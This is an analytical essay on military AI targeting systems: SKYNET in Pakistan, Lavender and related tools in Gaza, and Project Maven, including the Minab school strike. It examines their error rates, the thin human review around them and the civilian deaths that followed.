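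Hosni and Vulpiani note that Zaidan was certainly "linked" to al-Qaeda in one sense, since he had met its leader. The NSA needed to know whether he worked for al-Qaeda's aims, which probably no classifier could infer from such data. Even a real courier might not be a lawful target. Under Melzer's guidance for the Red Cross, a man who carries a leader's letters but has no part in fighting or in a specific attack may well remain a civilian.

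Officials probably suspected Zaidan before SKYNET scored him, since the slide gives his number in the government's database of people with suspected terrorist connections. The slide also labels him a member of al-Qaeda, but the presentation contains no evidence for this. An analyst who saw that label beside his high score could easily take each as support for the other, although both might come from the same reporting trips.

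### Whether anyone died because of a score

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica ran an article with a headline saying that SKYNET "may be killing thousands of innocent people". The article's main expert was Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which compiles statistics on abuses. Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to a summary in Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

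Ball's most quoted criticism was that the assessment was worthless if the NSA had tested its model on the records it used for training. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the NSA did not seem to have tested SKYNET on new data. That report is wrong about the courier phones, since according to the slides the analysts held each one out of training. It could be right about the 100,000 random phones, because the slides do not make clear whether the analysts trained and tested on the same ones. If they did, the false alarm rates are too low, because a random forest rarely flags phones it was trained to treat as innocent.

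Ball's other objections are harder to answer. He told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The NSA had only seven phones from known couriers, and couriers it hadn't found may have escaped notice because they used their phones differently. Lavender, which was trained on data about known members of armed groups in Gaza, raises a similar problem.

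The replies to the article mostly concerned how the NSA used the scores. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, summarises a Guardian article as saying that the method was a normal way to sift large datasets for candidates, that the couriers were leads for tracking the organisation and not likely targets, and that the slides presented an experiment that was not yet in operation. The first two points fit the documents well. Couriers had to be alive to lead anyone to bin Laden's successor, and the companion presentation calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. The third point is less certain, because the companion presentation lists "courier machine learning models" among the inputs to a wider system that was already producing reports.

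The dates also count against the claim that SKYNET led to thousands of deaths. That figure comes from the estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004. The drone campaign peaked in 2010, but SKYNET's test results are from June 2012. SKYNET cannot have selected most of those people unless the NSA had already used an earlier version for years, and no such version appears in the leaked documents.

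No public document shows that the United States attacked anyone because of a SKYNET score alone. Zaidan, the only high scorer widely known from the slides, was still running Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau in 2015, three years after the presentation. He later sued the US government, but the judge called his claim that he was on a kill list "mere speculation", according to Courthouse News. His survival is evidence against automatic strikes on high scorers, but his case is not typical because he was a prominent journalist living openly in the capital.

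The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about SKYNET, so it remains possible that the programme's scores contributed to some strikes. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was speaking about metadata in general and did not mention SKYNET. Drone crews did rely on phones to locate their targets, and SKYNET, which picked out phones to watch, could have supplied some of those phones.

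Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it most likely that people weighed metadata analysis alongside other sources before a strike. That would be much safer than letting software choose targets if the other sources were independent of the score, but they might not have been. Suppose a high score leads analysts to watch a man's phone, and they find that he often visits a town where militants meet. The visits look like separate evidence, but the classifier may have chosen him because of them. The file that reaches a commander may contain the man's name, photograph, contacts and journeys, but not the 1 percent precision of the list on which his number first appeared.

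Just Security also says the government put far more resources and analytical tools into identifying targets than into verifying that people were civilians. SKYNET's analysts built a model of how couriers use phones, but the slides show no equivalent for reporters, traders or lorry drivers. The analysts would have needed those people's records to tell them apart from couriers.

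## Lavender: scoring the population of Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say that scores from Lavender, a system comparable to SKYNET, led the air force to bomb thousands of people in their homes in Gaza. For SKYNET, no public document ties a death to a score alone. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, reported the accounts of six anonymous officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war that began in October 2023. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

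According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Anyone who scored above a threshold that officers could change became a potential target. At the peak, the software marked about 37,000 people. How many of them were attacked is unknown. If adult men made up a quarter of the population and nearly everyone marked was a man, Lavender marked about one in sixteen men.

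Israel had scored Palestinians before Lavender. Goodfriend (2026), in the New York Review of Books, describes software built after a rise in attacks by individuals in the mid-2010s. It used phone records, social media accounts and details such as marital status to find people who resembled known assailants, and rated them from one to ten. A high score could lead to surveillance or arrest. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, used a newer tool in the Gaza war of May 2021. The Jerusalem Post reported that the unit's head of data science, identified only as Colonel Yoav, said in a 2023 lecture that the new methods had helped to produce 200 targets in ten days. He said that this had sometimes taken almost a year in the past. So people could already be killed, and not only arrested, for resembling a suspect before Lavender became publicly known.

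### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Press accounts often run together three Israeli tools that did different jobs.

| Tool | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A score for each person | Marking a civilian as a fighter |
| The Gospel | Buildings and other structures to attack | Treating a civilian building as a military one |
| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a marked person seems to have come home | Following a phone that someone else is carrying |

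Wood and colleagues note that the Gospel could propose bridges, tunnels and power installations as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Goodfriend, citing Abraham's sources, reports that most of the Gospel's suggestions were private homes. A house could therefore become a target because the Gospel proposed it or because a man Lavender had marked lived there.

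Officers copied names from Lavender's list into Where's Daddy?, which tracked phones and alerted them when a marked man appeared to enter his family's house. The officers told Abraham that the military attacked men at home because surveillance could easily link each person to a house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works.

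None of the three systems fires a weapon. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, discusses Lavender as a decision-support system, so its effect depends on what officers did with the score.

### From senior commanders to anyone above the threshold

Before October 2023, the Israeli military reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders whom it was willing to kill at home with civilians nearby. To designate a man as one, an officer had to cross-check evidence of his rank, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was at home. That was manageable for a few dozen men. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the military extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank.

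This first change affected the state of the evidence, but did not obviously alter who could lawfully be attacked. Israel's position is that membership of an organised armed group's military wing is enough. Melzer's guidance for the Red Cross is narrower because it requires a lasting combat function, but most junior fighters would meet that too. As for the evidence, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who they were.

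Political leaders also wanted more strikes than the existing target lists allowed. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the additional targets. It probably supplied many of them, but the total includes buildings as well as people, and nobody has published how many of the targets came from Lavender.

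In the first two weeks, according to Abraham's sources, officers entered several thousand people into the home-tracking systems: members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank crews, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. These criteria are closely tied to fighting. The list later grew to everyone Lavender had marked, including some minors. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

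B. said that the military also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative at times, and that the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. He thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on such people, since they helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers. Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left, counts as an operative. Goodfriend cites New York Times reporting that the military also treated money changers and lookouts as valid targets. Legally, a lookout who reports troop movements for an attack may well be taking part in hostilities, while a money changer is much closer to the financiers whom Melzer classes as civilians.

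Finally, the threshold changed with the demand for targets. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough score, officers attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets". B. described this as changing where the bar was set for what a Hamas operative is, which combines two decisions. An officer who sees only a longer list of names cannot tell whether it grew because of a lower threshold, which adds people about whom the evidence is weaker, or a broader definition, which adds people who are not fighters however strong the evidence is.

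The signs may also have lost their meaning without anyone changing them. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, described how to build a "target machine" much like Lavender. He listed features that could raise a person's rating, including frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. In peacetime, someone who keeps changing phones and addresses may be hiding. On 13 October 2023, Israel told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes within 24 hours. After that, a change of address could mean that someone had obeyed the order, and people often lost their phones or passed them to relatives. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender used these features or whether its engineers adjusted them once the war began.

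### Learning from a list of known members

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both categories, in this case known members and known non-members. An army has a list of suspected members but no verified list of non-members. Everyone else is unlabelled, and some of them are members the army has not found.

SKYNET's analysts could treat their 100,000 random phones as innocent because couriers were so rare. The same assumption would fail in Gaza. If 40,000 of its 2.3 million residents belonged to the armed groups, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,700 members, and labeling them innocent would train the software to treat their habits as signs of innocence.

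Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for this situation. The software learns to distinguish people on the list from people who are not on it, and then works out how likely each unlisted person is to be a member. That last step needs an assumption. The simplest is that the known members are a random sample of all members. Every member then has the same chance of being on the list, whatever his habits. Call that chance *c*. For people with any given set of features:

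chance of being on the list = *c* × chance of being a member

If the army knows one member in five, *c* is 0.2. If people with a certain pattern of calls have a 10 percent chance of being on the list, dividing by 0.2 gives a 50 percent chance that any one of them is a member. An analyst who doesn't know *c* can still rank people correctly, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

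B.'s remark about junior members is a strong reason to doubt the assumption. If Israel had mainly tracked senior men, its list would over-represent people who behave like senior men, along with anyone careless enough to be noticed. The constant then has to be replaced by something that varies from person to person:

chance of being on the list = chance of being a member × chance that the army knows about such a member

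In an invented example of how this affects the scores, 1,000 people change phones often and belong to large chat groups, and another 1,000 do neither.

| | Many phones, large chat groups | Quiet phone use |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 400 |
| Members the army knows | 100 | 20 |
| Chance of being on the list | 10% | 2% |
| Estimated chance of membership, if *c* is 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| True chance of membership | 20% | 40% |

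The software ranks the first group far above the second, although the second contains twice as many members. The estimates still imply the correct total of 600 members, so an intelligence officer who compared that total with a good estimate of the organization's size would find nothing wrong. The score measures how closely a person resembles the members already known to intelligence.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on rescue workers may treat a burst of calls after an explosion as a sign of membership, and so raise the scores of ambulance drivers and anyone else who makes such calls. The source said that training on these people's communication profiles meant the system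 would pick out many more civilians when it ran on the whole population.

The evidence that Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning is good but indirect. Human Rights Watch identified the method from Colonel Yoav's presentation, and believes the tool he described is "either Lavender or another tool" based on the same technology. His lecture fits that method, since he said his unit knew only some members of a group and used data science to find the rest. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as saying the system works from a list of "previously incriminated people". The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak go further in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), where Rehak states as a fact that Lavender uses the method. Human Rights Watch's wording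 is safer because no outsider has inspected the software.

Human Rights Watch also says that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a large population. That is too harsh on the mathematics, which works well when its assumption holds and which researchers have extended to some cases where it does not. The assumption is hard to test in Gaza because testing it requires finding members by some independent route, such as captured membership rolls, and comparing them with the ones already known. Colonel Yoav said that intelligence officers' feedback helped to improve the algorithm. But feedback could make the algorithm worse if officers mostly reviewed people near the top of the ranking, since each person they confirmed would add another example of the type the software already ranked highly.

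### What "90 percent accurate" measured

Until about two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. On that basis the army approved sweeping use of the list. After that, officers did not have to examine why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

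The 90 percent figure measures precision, and it is not implausible. If Gaza had 40,000 members of armed groups, a list of 37,000 names that was 90 percent correct would contain 33,300 members and 3,700 other people. The false positive rate would be about 0.16 percent, close to the 0.18 percent of SKYNET's original random forest. SKYNET's list would still have been almost entirely wrong, because couriers were far rarer in Pakistan than members of armed groups were in Gaza.

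Chance in drawing the sample was not a serious problem either. With 300 cases, the margin of error is about three and a half percentage points each way. The trouble lies in what the checkers counted as correct. Suppose that the 300 people in the sample were as follows:

| People in the sample | Number | Running share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 180 | 60% |
| Members of the military wing with no fighting role | 50 | 77% |
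| Police, civil defence workers and former members | 40 | 90% |
| No connection with Hamas | 30 | 100% |

In this invented example, a checker who asks whether each person is affiliated with Hamas will report 90 percent accuracy. One who asks about membership of the military wing, the test in Israel's own account of the law, will report 77 percent, and one who applies Melzer's test will report 60 percent. The real sample may have contained hardly any police officers, but Hamas governed Gaza and employed its police, so "affiliated with Hamas" described many people who had never fought. Abraham's sources did not say which definition the checkers used. B. spoke as if the 10 percent counted as errors in the real check were people outside the military wing, but that is reassuring only if he knew how the checkers had classified people.

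The result also applied only to the threshold and weeks sampled. Officers later attacked at lower thresholds, where precision would normally be worse, and by then many more phones had changed hands. It is unclear whether the checkers had any information that the software lacked. If they used the same phone records, they could have repeated its mistakes and counted them as correct identifications.

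Two of the officers defended relying on the figure. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost somebody on 7 October. This is a reasonable argument for measuring error instead of relying on judgement, particularly among people who said they were in a vengeful mood. It would be much stronger if anyone had measured how often human analysts wrongly incriminated people under the older procedure. Another source said that in war there is no time to incriminate every target, so verification was worth an officer's time only for senior commanders. But a private asleep in his family's house is about the least urgent target an army has, and the time pressure came from the number of targets the army had decided to attack.

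### Twenty seconds to check for a male voice

B. said he spent about 20 seconds confirming that a junior suspect was male before approving a strike. The military wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a software mistake, and it was easy to tell a man from a woman by voice. He did dozens of these checks a day and felt that he added nothing but a stamp of approval. Officers had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so once they saw that Lavender was usually right.

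B. also said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger. The check would catch a phone that had passed to a wife but miss one that had passed to a son, because his voice is male. Suppose that 100 names include ten errors, three of them women. The check would remove the three women, leaving 97 names, and the seven remaining errors would all be civilian men. In Pakistan, being a man of a certain age was reportedly one of the signs that drew attention to someone. In Gaza, being male served as confirmation, although about half the population would have passed the check.

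The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reports a 20-second review, but describes it as a "time constrained target" procedure used once the AI has picked up a potential victim. That sounds like a decision about whether to fire at somebody who may soon disappear, and may not be the voice check that B. described, so the matching 20-second figure is weak corroboration. The National adds that the military routinely ran its systems at confidence levels as low as 80 percent. If those confidence levels were accurate, about one in five people identified at 80 percent confidence would be the wrong person.

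### The other people in the house

Two sources told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member. In the past, it had allowed none for men of that rank. B. recalled that the limit was 15 at first, with little attempt to count anyone, then fell to five and later rose again. He said the limit of five had made it very hard to attack, because it ruled out bombing a house with the whole family at home. For some senior commanders, the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said the corresponding figure for a low-level commander in that war was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

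The army estimated the number of civilians in a house by formula, and officers no longer watched the house to see who was there. Software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who seemed to have left the neighbourhood. Abraham explains that if half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten counted as a house of five.

Even if the figure for the neighbourhood was right, this method was biased towards approving strikes. If ten houses each held a family of ten and five of the families left, the formula would give five people per house, and all ten houses would pass under a limit of five civilians. But officers attacked when Where's Daddy? reported a marked man at home, which tended to select the houses whose families had stayed. In this example, each of those houses would contain nine people besides the marked man. Displaced relatives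 made the true number higher still. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

The input data was also poor. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The military relied on which phone masts people's phones connected to when estimating who had left. After Israel cut off the electricity, many people could not charge their phones, so families who had stayed could be counted as having left.

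Sometimes the marked man was not in the house when it was bombed. One source described an alert at 8 p.m. and a strike at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved his family to another house, and two other families with children were in the building. The sources also said that the army generally used unguided bombs for junior targets, to save the expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house.

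These choices affected the number of civilian deaths far more than Lavender's error rate did. An officer called A. gave the example of a strike on one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If ten such strikes all hit real members, members make up 10 of the 110 dead, or 9 percent. If Lavender is wrong about one of the ten men, the share falls only to 8 percent.

### The army's own list of the dead

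In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence checked after each assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that in this war the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. The air force reported whether the building had blown up. In Operation Haymaker, the US military recorded the unidentified people it killed as enemies. In Gaza, if the sources are right, the army often did not find out whether a strike on a junior target had killed anyone it was looking for, so it could not have learned from these strikes whether the 90 percent accuracy figure still held.

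The military kept a database of fighters it believed it had killed. Graham-Harrison and Abraham (2025) found in a Guardian report that it had about 9,000 entries in May 2025, equal to 17 percent of the 53,000 Palestinians killed in Gaza by then. Many writers have concluded that the other 83 percent were civilians.

The conclusion goes too far because, as with Haymaker, nobody can assume that all the unidentified dead were civilians. Some of the 44,000 people missing from the database must have been fighters whom the army killed without identifying them, perhaps buried in tunnels. If 9,000 of them were fighters, the share of fighters would be 34 percent. The count of fighters could also be too high, because a police officer whom the army had wrongly listed as an operative would count as a dead fighter. The database covers every kind of attack in the war, so it cannot show Lavender's error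 rate. But according to Ben Daniel, the deputy chief of staff described all of the roughly 70,000 dead as "terrorists", which is very hard to believe given the army's own record.

### The military's denials and what the witnesses could see

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's military, denied having any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. It also said commanders must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, not by category.

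The first of these denials is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture, in which a serving officer publicly described a system that uses a list of known dangerous people to find others. The military may mean that no software makes the final identification, and the colonel also said that people make the decisions. The statement about directives could be accurate and the officers' account also true, since they were describing weeks in which, they said, nobody applied the usual checks. But the statement contradicts them on one important point, because they said the army authorised officers to skip verification for junior targets, while the IDF says verification is compulsory.

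Other critics of the report argue that intelligence officers saw only the start of a longer process. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) discusses the view of the Israeli legal scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan that these tools are used at a very preliminary stage, after which lawyers and senior officers review the target. Elliott thinks the two accounts can be reconciled. They would be compatible, for example, if the later reviews covered senior commanders and planned strikes on buildings but not the mass of junior suspects. But B., who worked at the stage where officers approved the bombings, said that a man on the list who passed the voice check could be bombed after only an examination of collateral damage. A lawyer reviewing the target later might have seen a file that described the man as a Hamas operative, with no sign that the description came from a score.

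The witnesses also disagree about timing, which supports the view that each saw only part of the process. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, and one source says everybody on it was included a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. But an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior members took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. E.'s account would put most of this bombing before the sample check, whereas the other sources' version would put thousands of strikes after it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection, but finds that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy.

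The documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. The directors interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers and all with their identities concealed. One described hundreds of cases in which he heard a television or a crying baby, knew that a family was at home, and cleared the strike. His account bears directly on whether officers knew in advance that they would kill civilians.

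The film is less useful as independent confirmation of the Lavender report. Abraham wrote that report and worked on the Guardian's database story. The directors say some of the soldiers' testimony had already appeared in his earlier articles, so some of the 24 may be among the original six. Goodfriend's interviews with intelligence personnel are a partial check. A reservist told her in 2025 that political leaders wanted massive destruction, and that producing targets rapidly would cause enormous damage even if everyone acted professionally.

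Abraham and Szor go further, concluding that many strikes were meant to kill civilians and that the presence of a target was incidental. If so, "drift" would be the wrong word for much of what happened, since nobody was trying very hard to track the condition to begin with. The testimony about known families and generous limits is consistent with that conclusion, but also with an army that wanted to kill as many Hamas members as possible and cared very little who died with them. The difference matters a great deal in law, because intent separates some of the gravest crimes from reckless ones.

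Woodcock and Rehak make the legal case against the software itself in *Automating civilian harm*, a June 2026 paper, and conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of armed conflict. In the interview, Woodcock describes the score as the probability of membership in militant groups or of "closeness" to them, and Rehak calls it a statistical likeness to known cases. If these descriptions are literally correct, the score is unsuitable as grounds for an attack, because civilians do not lose their protection by being close to an armed group. But Rehak attributes what is known about the data to investigative journalism, including Abraham's, so the paper cannot settle the factual dispute with the IDF. An analyst who used a high score only as a reason to start investigating someone would not break the law. Woodcock and Rehak's conclusion is therefore strongest for the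 weeks in which, if the officers are right, a high score and a male voice were enough for an attack.

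## Project Maven: Somalia, Syria and the Minab school

Project Maven, the US military's main AI programme for targeting, began by finding people and vehicles in drone video, a simpler job than scoring people, as SKYNET and Lavender did. It has since grown into the platform on which US forces assemble their target lists, and they were using it on the day in February 2026 when American missiles hit a primary school in Iran.

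### What Maven does

*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, describes two parts of Project Maven. The first is computer vision software, which developers train on large amounts of drone and satellite footage. It then marks similar shapes in new footage as people, vehicles or buildings. The second is the Maven Smart System, a single display that combines drone, satellite and radar feeds with text reports. Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests about the project, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

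Besides displaying detections, the platform now picks out the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates plans of attack, including which munitions to use, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners click, drag and drop to build a strike in minutes, a task that once took hours or days. Defense Department policy still requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. The system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to the July 2026 commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

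Shabibi writes that the detection software recognises "enemy personnel and vehicles". It can do this for a tank or a missile launcher, whose shape shows what it is for. In most other cases the software can only find a person or a pickup truck, and someone has to work out whose side the person is on.

Even simple detection was unreliable for years. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since.

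### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven's algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on. The Somalia deployment was at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. The United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Engineers had trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

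Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. That higher toll is weak evidence of a broader change, since one or two very deadly strikes could produce it.

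None of this isolates Maven's effect, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in the same year. Looser rules would probably produce more strikes, and more deaths per strike if they let commanders attack on weaker evidence or closer to civilians. Software that finds more possible targets could have the same two effects. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the military has never released a list of which strikes used Maven.

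The Intercept, which published the study jointly with Airwars, ran it under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The headline is accurate about the timing, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The study's more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reply to people who promote military AI as a way to spare civilians. This conclusion doesn't rule out that Maven helped, since deaths under the looser rules might have been higher without it.

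The military first publicly connected Maven with particular strikes in February 2024, more than six years after the software reached these wars. After US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars calls this the first such statement. Investigators of earlier strikes had no way to know that Maven might have played a part.

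### A vehicle near Barisha

An earlier strike that has since come to light took place in October 2019, during a US special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

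Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle that night, which an engineer would have counted as a success. The commander had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the men inside were a threat. It is not publicly known what he saw on the screen, or whether anything besides the vehicle's presence made it look hostile.

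Better detection can increase the number of such judgements. Suppose that 20 vehicles pass near a raid and one of them carries fighters. Human observers notice five of the 20, while the software finds them all. The soldiers no longer risk missing the fighters, but the commander now has to assess 20 vehicles instead of five in the same few minutes, and 19 of them carry civilians.

### How a school kept a military label

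On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the base was still next door.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated them since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that by 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Post noted that the school might still have been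 affiliated with the Guard's navy, but that affiliation would not make the children a military target.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's main target database, still listed the building as part of the base. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes the one known attempt at a correction, in 2019, when an analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the officers who chose targets.

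The building came up for review several times after that, and nobody changed the entry. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The Decoder, citing the New York Times, also reports that the military's imagery was seven years old. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the playground had already been visible for at least a year, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. Reviewers could have identified the school from them, but may only have been checking that the building was still standing.

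Three sources told CNN that senior officials had also received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the alerts were part of the software in which the Pentagon develops targets. In a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen says commanders went ahead for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

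Bloomberg's sources described what looks like the opposite problem. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. The two accounts may concern different software or different kinds of warning. A warning that a record is old could apply to hundreds of sites on the list, so it would not single out any of them. A warning that the record for this building conflicted with recent pictures would have singled out the school, but nobody has reported that officers received one. Still, the general warning should have been enough to make someone check.

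### The counts of the dead

The death toll is uncertain, and Iranian sources alone have given several figures. The prosecutor in Minab published the most detailed count, which lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a higher total, which Iranian authorities gave the New York Times in March. It also matched some of the reported names with those on body bags and caskets. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that at least 95 people were also wounded. Just Security's legal study *When Intelligence Fails* gives a death toll close to those in early news reports.

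| Dead | Whose count |
|---|---|
| 156, including 120 pupils | Minab prosecutor's final count, in Crust News |
| At least 157, including 120 schoolchildren | Woodcock and Dorsey |
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg, in Erfan |
| At least 165 | Just Security |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, in Cohen |

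The prosecutor's count is probably the best available. It is itemised, and it is lower than the totals other Iranian sources had already publicised, even though an Iranian official had an incentive to choose a high one. Some American statements combine figures from different counts. In July, US senators wrote of about 120 children among roughly 175 dead, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026). That would mean about 55 adults died, which neither Iranian breakdown supports.

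An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that there was still no complete list of the dead and that the number of munitions was unknown. Bloomberg reported two missiles, while Just Security described three strikes on the compound.

### Old data, skipped checks or reliance on Maven

All the accounts trace the mistake to the old label, and armed forces made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. The Decoder notes that some US target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The dispute about Minab is over why nobody caught the error in time.

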